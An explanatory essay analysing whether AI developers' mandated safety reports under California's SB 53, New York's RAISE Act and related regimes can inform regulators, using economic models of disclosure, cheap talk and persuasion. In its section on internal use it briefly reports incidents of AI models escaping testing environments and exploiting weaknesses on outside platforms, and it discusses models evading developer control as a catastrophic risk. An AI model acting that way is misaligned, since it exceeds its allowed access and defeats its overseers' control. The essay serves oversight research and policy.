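# Can safety reports from AI developers inform the regulators who depend on them?

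## What AI developers must report, and why regulators depend on them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few recent laws require them to write safety reports, which describe a model's risks to regulators or the public. The best known is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, the tests staff ran and the safeguards they added. Developers send other safety reports to a government office in confidence, or write them after an accident. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also enacted one. The European Union uses a code of practice attached to its AI Act. Under all of these rules, the company examines its own model and officials read what it sends.

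Every three months, a large AI developer sends an official at California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its own risk assessment for a model that only the company's engineers use. In this quarter's summary, which is invented for this example, the company rates the catastrophic risk as low, as it did last quarter. The official has never used the model or seen the test results, and nobody outside the company has written about it. How much should the new summary change her estimate of the risk?

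A safety report is informative if its content is more likely under some levels of risk than under others. A regulator learns a good deal from a report if a company with a dangerous model would probably have written something different, but nothing if it would have used the same words, however honest the writers were. The law has some influence on how informative reports are, because it determines what developers must put in writing and who may read it.

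### The duties, law by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

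SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model does not count. A developer could therefore truthfully report "low catastrophic risk" for a model whose worst foreseeable accident would kill 40 people.

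Each large developer must publish a safety framework, a standing document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them, and must review it at least once a year. SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework, including the developer's use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risks from its internal use of them. Another is the developer's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the legislature left the quality of that approach to the company. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis from the last days before the bill passed, states that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and asks developers to explain "whether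 and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report at or before the release of each new or substantially modified model. A developer below the revenue threshold must include seven items, none of which is an assessment of danger: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet this requirement with a system card that contains all the required information.

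A separate provision of SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The law doesn't list what this summary must contain, though it does for the transparency report. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's annual report to the Legislature and the Governor covers only incidents. The clause that lets the office share material with other state agencies or the federal government mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not the internal-use summaries.

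An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators moved them into the confidential channel to meet opponents' concerns. There is a decent argument for secrecy, since a description of an unreleased model's weak points could help an attacker, and a company may write more freely for a few readers than for the public. But the change also kept the summaries from outside researchers, who might have noticed if one did not fit the other evidence.

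SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, its term for a short list of serious events, to the same office. Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer decides what to redact, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

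New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was a different kind of law from California's until amendments brought the two close together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two statutes and finds that they require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

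New York differs from California in who receives the reports and what that body can do. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a new office inside the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. California's statute gives the Office of Emergency Services a much smaller rulemaking role, mainly to accept equivalent federal standards for incident reporting. Of any American agency, New York's new office seems the most likely to prescribe what a developer's risk summary must contain, though it has not yet opened.

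*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI regimes by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all nine require developers to write a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted or summary form, assess the model's risks, and mitigate them. Illinois SB 315 includes these four duties and also requires third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

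Europe's reporting duties come from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. When a signatory places a model on the European market, it sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report that sets out the model's risk assessment and safeguards. According to CSIS, the European regime covers more models than any American state law, because its computing threshold is lower and the authorities can designate smaller models directly. It also covers risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that the American definitions omit.

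| Regime | Status, December 2026 | Main safety reports | Timing | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report; internal-use risk summary; incident reports | Framework: yearly review. Transparency report: at or before release. Internal-use summary: every three months, or on a schedule the developer proposes | Framework and transparency report: the public, after redactions. The rest: the Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
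| New York RAISE Act | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | Same framework and transparency report as California; incident reports | Transparency report: at or before release | Framework and transparency report: the public. Incident reports: a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Safety framework; risk assessment, with compulsory third-party evaluation | Regular updates to the framework | Framework: the public, in full or redacted |
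| EU Code of Practice | Operating; companies choose to sign | Safety framework; model report; incident reports | Model report: when the model goes on the market | Model report: the Commission's AI Office. Framework: the public, at least in summary |

No federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts so far: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a March 2026 White House legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The closest bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party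 auditing and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the state laws.

Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text had not been released ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him once Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

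The federal government has influenced state reporting law without any statute. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with similar duties (published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but it died in the Senate.

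### Four ways the regulator depends on the company

An official who doubts a safety report would want to check it against the model, but SB 53 gives her few occasions to see one. The transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore use a powerful model in-house for months, to write software or help build its successor, and routinely disclose only the confidential summary.

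Internal use matters because a model can do damage during testing, before a transparency report is due. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement by the Governor of California on 18 November, cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

If the company handed over a copy of the model, the official would still need the computers to run it, and serious testing means running a large model many thousands of times. Nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press (Hatheway, 2026). That figure somewhat overstates the obstacle, since a state with a budget could rent much of this capacity. California's SB 53 sets up a consortium to design a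 public computing cluster, CalCompute, but even the consortium is conditional on an appropriation. A framework for creating the cluster is due to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and a working cluster would come some time after that.

Expert staff are harder to hire. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities cannot match, and a state emergency agency is unlikely to do better than a university. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, notes where some of its contributors went after finishing their work on it. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the state's own policy report in 2025, is now at Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, went to the Office of Emergency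 Services, so some experts do move into government. But few people understand both the models and the law, and the companies are competing to hire them.

Staff shortages also make it harder for an agency to interpret the reports it receives. A developer might write in a summary that its model fell short of a threshold for helping to build a biological weapon. To ask a useful question about that claim, agency staff have to know how such tests work, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and which results they might have left out.

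Where access is voluntary, the regulator also needs the company to keep granting it. The clearest example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models for national security risks. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. In the spring of 2026, the White House considered a firmer arrangement after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS reports that the June executive order established only a voluntary framework.

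A testing body that relies on developers' invitations has to consider whether it will be invited back. Hatheway accepts that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous but denies that they are independent of industry influence, noting that the centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Her argument is about incentives, and she gives no example of CAISI softening a finding.

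The federal government does have some power over these companies. In the same month as the voluntary order, it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model. But the voluntary agreements don't give officials a milder power that they could use routinely to insist on another test or a fuller answer. State officials have a smaller version of this problem. SB 53 makes the reports compulsory, but it only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in the transparency report, so any detail beyond the statutory list is voluntary.

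### The case for relying on developers anyway

The people who designed this arrangement knew that regulators would depend on developers and thought this was worth accepting. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 followed three months later.

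A developer's staff designed the model, watched it train and tested it, so they know things about it that nobody else does. The legislature could not have specified an adequate test itself, because the science of testing these models is not settled. Bommasani and colleagues refer to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". A statute that prescribed a particular biology test in 2025 would have turned a provisional method into a legal standard, and companies would have kept passing the test after it stopped measuring anything important.

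Mistakes of that kind are hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues use the early history of the internet to argue that early design and governance choices limit later ones for a long time. The drafters of SB 53 evidently worried about their own thresholds too, since the law requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider every year who should count as a frontier developer.

Regulators face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Regulating too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting too long for better knowledge may leave people exposed to serious harm. The researchers propose compulsory disclosure as a way out. Developers would choose their own safety practices but have to reveal the evidence behind them. Officials could then gather material for better rules while companies remained free to change their methods as the models change. Even a legislature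 that intended to regulate strictly in 2028 would want to collect that material in 2026.

Organizations that had no part in designing the law also support this position. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that lawmakers should start with mandatory disclosure because detailed rules would fall behind the technology. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks. There is also a political argument for disclosure. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. Legislators in 2025 may therefore have had a practical choice only between a disclosure law and no law.

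The 2025 report concluded from the history of consumer products and energy that building on industry expertise works when robust mechanisms exist to verify safety claims independently. The legislature enacted less of this second half of the formula. It dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 before passing SB 53, and the two auditing laws that California added in September 2026 do not require developers to commission an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

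Commentators disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides for. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say its approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

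The critics have the stronger argument, at least on the internal-use summaries. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers file. It also requires the office to set up a channel for receiving the summaries and to keep them safe, but the same provisions do not require the office to review them. California's government now seems to accept part of the criticism. The recommendations that the governor announced in November, which remain proposals, would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing through training, development and deployment.

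The argument from the evidence dilemma also assumes that the reports contain evidence. A developer's report helps the next legislature if it states what the developer measured and would have been different had the measurements been worse. If a safe company and a dangerous one both send a paragraph that rates the risk as low, the office will collect four such paragraphs a year from each, and the legislators who write the stricter rules will know about as much as legislators did in 2025.

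## When a report tells the regulator nothing

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and a regulator can use it to calculate how much a safety report should change her mind. Besides her starting estimate of the risk, she needs to know how often the developers of dangerous models send a report like the one in front of her, and how often the developers of safe models do. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Her new odds that the model is dangerous equal her old odds multiplied by this ratio:

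*odds after the report = odds before × P(this report if the risk is serious) ÷ P(this report if it is not)*

If the ratio is 1, her odds don't change. Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal "neutral" in *Good News and Bad News*, an early paper on how interested parties disclose evidence.

Suppose 100 developers each report on one AI model, and 20 of the models carry a serious risk. A report is reassuring if it states that the risk is acceptable or that the model crossed no capability threshold. If all 80 developers with safe models and 19 of the 20 with risky ones send reassuring reports, the regulator receives 99 of them, 19 about risky models. A reassuring report should then lower her estimate of the chance that a model is risky only from 20% to 19.2%. If just 6 of the 20 developers with risky models send one, she receives 86 reassuring reports, and her estimate should fall to 7.0%.

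The false reassurance rate is the share of seriously risky cases in which the developer's report was reassuring. It is 95% in the first example and 30% in the second. The reports could be worded identically in both examples, so the regulator can't judge how informative a report is just by reading it.

Economists say that developers pool when low-risk and high-risk developers send the same report, and that they separate when the two groups send different reports. The developers in the first example come close to pooling. Only the twentieth risky developer sends an alarming report, and since no safe developer does, the regulator can be sure that its model is dangerous. Under Bayes' rule, her estimates across all 100 models must average the 20% she started with. Since she hears bad news about only one model, good news about the other 99 can't lower her estimate for each of them by much.

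The false reassurance rate also affects which developers she investigates. Suppose she opens an inquiry whenever she puts the risk above 10%. At a rate of 95%, she would investigate all 100 developers, as she would without any reports. At 30%, she would investigate only the 14 developers who sent alarming reports, though she would miss six risky models.

The official in California reads a new summary every quarter. If the 95% rate applied independently to each summary, four reassuring ones in a row would lower her estimate to 16.9%. But a company's reporting habits probably change little from one quarter to the next. If 19 of the 20 risky developers would always rate the risk as low and the other never would, her estimate would stay at 19.2% after the first reassuring summary, however many more arrived.

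In practice nobody tells the regulator the false reassurance rate, and she has few confirmed cases of serious risk to estimate it from. A developer may send a reassuring report about a dangerous model because its staff are concealing the danger or because their tests missed it. Economists have studied concealment for more than forty years, and their results depend heavily on whether anyone can check what the company writes.

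### Claims that nobody can check

Cheap talk is communication that the receiver cannot verify and that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982) gave the classic account in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender passes a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both, and the two want somewhat different decisions. Crawford and Sobel look for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

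There is always an equilibrium in which the developer writes the same report whatever the risk, and the regulator ignores it. The regulator is right to ignore it because it carries no information, and the developer has no reason to write a better report for a regulator who won't use it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* from a graduate course at MIT, calls this a babbling equilibrium and compares it to pooling. He adds that babbling is the only possible result if the sender always wants the same one of two decisions, whatever the truth is. A developer that wanted to release its model however dangerous it was would be in this position.

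Most developers are probably less extreme. A company would not want to release a model that would help someone kill thousands of people, but it may accept more risk than the regulator would. Suppose each AI model has a safe level of freedom between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. A higher level lets the company deploy the model more widely and with fewer safeguards. The regulator wants to grant exactly the safe level, and the developer wants ten points more.

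Exact reports can't be credible under these conditions. If the regulator believed whatever number she read, a developer whose safe level was 40 would report 50. If she learned to subtract ten, developers would add twenty. In Wolitzky's version of the theory, the developer can credibly send at most two different messages, which amount to "below 30" and "above 30". The regulator responds by granting the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like 40, which is 25 points from either grant, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. Developers below 30 prefer the lower grant and those above 30 prefer the higher one, so neither group gains by lying.

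The number of usable messages depends on how far apart the two sides' wishes are. If the developer wants one point more than the regulator, seven messages are possible. With a gap of five points there are three, and with a gap of 25 or more there is only one, so the report tells the regulator nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

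This result suggests that a regulator who can't check a report won't make it more informative by asking for longer or more precise prose. Developers also have a reason to want checks. In the example, both sides do better on average when messages are more informative, so a company that doesn't yet know how its next model will turn out would want the regulator to be able to believe its reports.

Wolitzky also describes an exception that Chakraborty and Harbaugh discovered. A seller with two goods wants the customer to buy one of them and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly say which is better, because it gains nothing by naming the wrong one. In their example, this honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer might truthfully tell a regulator whether its model was more dangerous in cyberattacks or in biology, even if it would never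 admit that both risks were high. This works only if the two answers cause the company equal trouble. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, since even a slight preference for one answer could determine what the sender says.

A safety report differs slightly from cheap talk because a developer can be fined for a false statement. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) extended Sobel and Crawford's theory by adding a second kind of message, for which misreporting is costly. As that cost shrinks, his model approaches pure cheap talk. A fine that is tiny compared with a developer's gains may therefore have little effect on how informative its reports are.

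### When silence counts as bad news

Reports are much more likely to inform a regulator when the company can prove what it writes. Milgrom (1981) reached this conclusion, as did Grossman (1981) in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In both theories, a seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, because buyers can verify any statement at no cost. Both wrote mainly about sales, but Milgrom also had in mind a regulated firm that tries to influence its regulator by choosing which data to provide.

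Suppose five developers have each measured how often their model completes a set of dangerous tasks, with results of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 50%. The developers at 10% and 30% would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the silent ones is now 70%, so the developer at 50% publishes too. The remaining two then average 80%, so the developer at 70% publishes. Only the developer at 90% is left, and the regulator can infer its result from its silence.

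Economists call this unravelling. It ends in complete separation, even though nobody made the developers publish anything. Vague statements fail to hide bad results for the same reason that silence does. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

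Unravelling is an argument against compulsory disclosure. Grossman showed that, under his assumptions, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. If AI developers met those assumptions, California could repeal the reporting duties in SB 53, keep a ban on false statements, and assume the worst of any company that kept quiet.

The assumptions are demanding, though. The first is that others can check the statement. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "The catastrophic risk is low" resembles the doctor's claim. "The model completed 12 of the 40 tasks in this test" is closer to the weight of the diamond, if someone else can run the test. Unravelling could force companies to disclose test results like this, but it doesn't apply to a company's overall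 verdict on risk, which is often the part of the report that a regulator most wants to rely on.

Grossman's remedy for qualities that nobody can verify is a warranty. A buyer can't easily check how well a manufacturer built a car but can see whether it breaks down, so a manufacturer that refuses to offer a full warranty reveals its doubts about the car. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a promise to pay for any harm its model causes. This might work for moderate accidents but would work badly for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and a developer that would go bankrupt anyway loses little by making the promise.

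### How a developer can stay silent safely

Unravelling also requires the regulator to know that the company has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that his theory assumes the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding information. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined what happens when outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for managers who know nothing.

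The effect is large even in a simple case. In the earlier example of 100 models, 20 of them risky, imagine that a decisive test exists, and that developers who run it publish good results and stay silent about bad ones. If every developer runs the test, only the 20 with risky models are silent, so the regulator can be certain that a silent developer's model is risky. If half of them run it, the silent group includes 50 developers who never tested, 10 of them with risky models, and 10 who tested and got bad results. The regulator should then put the risk for a silent developer at 20 in 60, or 33%. If only one developer in ten runs the test, her estimate is 21.7%, barely above the 20% she started with.

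A company with a bad result therefore benefits when other companies don't test, because its silence could mean that it didn't test either. A legislature can prevent this by requiring every developer to run a specified test, or at least to state whether it ran one. But the state may pick a poor test, which is why California avoided specifying any.

Robert Verrecchia, also an accounting scholar, had identified another obstacle in 1983. Disclosure may itself cost a company money, for instance by helping its competitors. The company then publishes only if its news is good enough to justify the cost, and outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has terrible or merely mediocre news.

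Suppose that risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that publishing harms a developer as much as a 10-point rise in the regulator's estimate of its risk. Developers with scores below 80 publish, and the regulator estimates an average score of 90 for those that don't. If the harm from publishing equals a 30-point rise, only developers below 40 publish, and the average for the rest drops to 70. At 50 points, nobody publishes, and the regulator assumes the average score for everyone.

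AI developers have legitimate secrets to protect, which is why SB 53 allows redactions. But a developer may leave out the same part of a report to hide an embarrassing result. A regulator can infer less from an omission when a legitimate reason for it is more plausible.

### When the developer chooses the test

The discussion so far has assumed that the evidence exists before the company decides what to do with it. But a developer largely chooses its own tests, so it also decides which evidence to create. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses the test but must report every result truthfully.

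In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, and must then disclose the full outcome to the judge.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor can win more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result is incriminating, the judge knows that guilt is as likely as innocence, so she convicts. The prosecutor wins 60 cases in 100 without lying, even though the judge understands how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

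The investigation is informative, since it moves the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt from 30% to either 50% or zero. But it doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants in 100 (the 30 who are guilty and the 40 whom the investigation cleared), and she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

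The same calculation applies to AI models. Suppose the regulator will restrict a model unless she puts the risk at 10% or less. Her starting estimate is 20%, so without a test she restricts every model. With a perfect test, she would restrict only the 20 risky models in every 100. The test that suits the developers best passes all 80 safe models and about 9 of the risky ones. A pass lowers her estimate to exactly 10%, so she leaves about 89 models unrestricted. The false reassurance rate is 44%, even though every developer has reported its result honestly.

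If she insists on a risk of 5% or less, the developers' ideal test can pass only about 4 of the 20 risky models, and the false reassurance rate falls to 21%. If she tolerates anything up to 25%, she leaves every model alone from the start, and the developers are better off with an uninformative test. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender cannot benefit from persuasion unless it has information it would want to share. A sceptical starting position is therefore valuable in itself for a regulator, because a company that faces restrictions by default has to produce evidence to escape them.

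This theory makes two assumptions that may not hold for AI developers. The first is that the prosecutor knows no more than the judge when choosing the investigation, whereas a developer usually has some idea of a model's abilities from earlier models and informal trials. The second is that the prosecutor can't start again after an unwelcome result. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to drug trials as a case where this is realistic, because a company must submit the design to the Food and Drug Administration before it collects any data, and departing from the design invalidates the study. A developer that can run several versions of a test in private and report only one doesn't face this constraint. That freedom won't necessarily help the developer, since a reader who suspects selective reporting will discount the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that senders never do better in other communication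 games than in theirs.

Even a test that the regulator chooses can have loopholes. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) show that when a regulator sees only a model's outputs, a company can sometimes satisfy a requirement by mixing two models that each fail it. Suppose the rule demands 70% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, and another does the reverse. Each model fails on its own, but a service that splits each group's requests evenly between them scores 75% for both groups and passes. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can screen out every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one only if any mixture of failing results also counts as failing. They warn that a checklist of separate requirements typically doesn't meet this condition.

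The regulator also may not know who controlled the report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank that sometimes publishes its official findings and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants, while a firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which it is reading. An AI developer's safety staff could be in a similar position. Suppose their reports have a false reassurance rate of 30% when they write freely, but every report is reassuring when management takes over. If the regulator thinks each case equally likely, the effective rate is 65%, and a reassuring report lowers her estimate from 20% to 14.0%, rather than to the 7.0% it would reach if she knew the staff had written freely.

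### When candour pays

A regulator who can catch and punish false reports is no longer limited to what developers choose to reveal. If a developer knows its model is dangerous, a candid report would lead to delay, redesign or restrictions, and a false reassuring report would avoid them. The developer gains B from the false report if nobody finds out. With probability *a*, the regulator detects the falsehood, and the developer loses B and pays a fine, F.

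The company keeps B with probability 1 − *a* and pays F with probability *a*, so a false report is worth (1 − *a*)B − *a*F on average. Candour, the baseline, is worth zero. Candour pays only if the first amount is negative, which means that *a*(B + F) must exceed B, or:

*a > B ÷ (B + F)*

Suppose B is $100 million. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, the regulator would have to detect more than 99% of false reports. A fine of $600 million would lower the required rate to 14.3%.

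However, the company may keep its gains even if it is caught. By the time the regulator discovers the falsehood, the company may have sold access to the model for a year and used it to build the next one. If it keeps B and pays only the fine, a false report is worth B − *a*F, and honest reporting is more profitable only if *a* exceeds B ÷ F. No detection rate is high enough for that unless the fine is larger than the gain.

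| Fine, when B = $100 million | Detection rate needed if the company forfeits B | Detection rate needed if it keeps B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 99% | No rate is enough |
| $100 million | Above 50% | No rate is enough |
| $600 million | Above 14.3% | Above 16.7% |

The power to take away the gains matters most when fines are small. With a $1 million fine, nearly all the deterrence comes from the threat of losing B. An agency that can order a company to withdraw a model, or give up the revenue from it, may deter more lying than one that can only impose a modest fine.

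The formula also shows how large B can be before a given penalty stops deterring false reports. If the regulator detects one false report in ten and the fine is $1 million, a developer does better by reporting honestly only when B is below about $111,000. A legislature could raise the fine, or it could reduce B, such as by treating companies that report their own problems more leniently. The regulator can raise *a* by gathering outside signals, meaning evidence about a model that reaches it without going through the developer.

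Singh and colleagues base their analysis on a similar condition, that a provider that breaks the rules must expect no net gain from entering the market. They also stress that evidence from a finite sample is noisy, so a regulator can misjudge a model by chance. Such errors are a problem when fines are very large. If investigators wrongly condemned 2% of honest reassuring reports, a $600 million fine would cost an honest developer an average of $12 million per report, and some of its lawyers would advise it to write less.

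The calculation leaves out several factors that affect real companies. A developer that deals with the same regulator for years risks losing her trust in all its later reports, which has the same effect as a larger F. Customers and investors may punish it too, although concern for reputation can also discourage a company from admitting a danger that its rivals have kept quiet about. Some of the staff who write a report would refuse on principle to sign a false one, or would tell the authorities, which raises *a*. Where knowingly lying in a report is a crime, the people who sign may personally face prison. On balance, these factors probably make outright lying less common than the formula suggests, particularly at companies where many people know the test results.

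### True reports that carry no information

The formula assumes that a developer with a dangerous model must either lie or admit the danger, but the developer can also write something true that a developer with a safe model would write too. For example, "We assessed the model under our safety framework and applied safeguards that we consider appropriate" could be accurate for either company. If both send this statement, which is called pooling, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement doesn't help the regulator tell them apart.

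Lying and pooling can each occur without the other. Suppose every developer reported half of the dangerous-task score it had measured. Nearly all of the reports would be false, but a regulator who knew about the practice could double each figure to recover the true score, so the reports would still separate the developers perfectly. Conversely, the sentence about appropriate safeguards could be true in every report she received and still leave her estimate at 20%.

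Selective reporting can make even hard numbers uninformative. Suppose a safe model passes any given safety test 90% of the time, a risky model passes 50% of the time, and a developer reports three passes. If the developer ran only those three tests, 73% of safe models would have passed them all, but only 12.5% of risky ones. The regulator should lower her estimate of the chance that the model is risky from 20% to 4.1%. If the developer ran 20 tests and picked three passes to report, more than 99.9% of both kinds of model would have passed enough tests to produce the same report, so her estimate should stay at 20%.

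Milgrom modelled this situation with a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. In equilibrium, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This protects the buyer because the buyer knows how many pieces of data the seller has. A regulator who doesn't know how many tests a company ran cannot make the same correction.

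A developer can also keep its reports reassuring by limiting what it finds out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models a sender who must spend resources to get information. She tells the receiver everything she has learned, but she chooses to learn less than she could. A company that did the same would have no damaging results to report and could answer every question honestly.

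Higher fines do little about these problems, because the truth-telling condition depends on the chance of detecting a falsehood, and a report that is vague, selective or based on shallow tests may contain none. If the regulator raises the fine F from $1 million to $600 million, a developer that had planned to lie can switch to a vague report and still avoid confessing. To make that report less useful to the developer, the regulator would have to demand answers that a safe company and a dangerous one could not both truthfully give.

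## How report formats let wording stay the same, and designs that make it vary

Here is an invented summary of the kind that a large developer might send to California's Office of Emergency Services about the internal use of its models:

> We assessed catastrophic risk from the internal use of our models under our safety framework, which we updated in August. Our models performed well in a range of safety evaluations and did not reach any critical capability threshold. We have applied appropriate safeguards, including monitoring and human oversight. We have omitted some details for security reasons. We assess the overall risk as low.

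A careful company and a reckless one could both send this text without writing anything false, because it gives only a yes-or-no answer about thresholds the company defined itself and describes the safeguards in free prose. The company also chose which tests to mention and which details to omit, and it changed its framework in August without listing the changes. Researchers have proposed formats that address many of these problems. The formats are meant mainly for published reports, but a regulator could ask for the same information in confidence.

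### Statements about thresholds

Suppose the "critical" threshold is a score of 60% on a 48-question biology test. One developer's model answers 10 questions correctly, and another's answers 28. Both developers can truthfully write that their models did not reach the threshold.

The regulator would learn much more from the scores and their uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how far chance could have moved a result, runs from about 12% to 34% for the model with 10 correct answers and from about 44% to 71% for the model with 28. The higher interval includes the threshold, so that model might have exceeded it on a slightly different set of questions.

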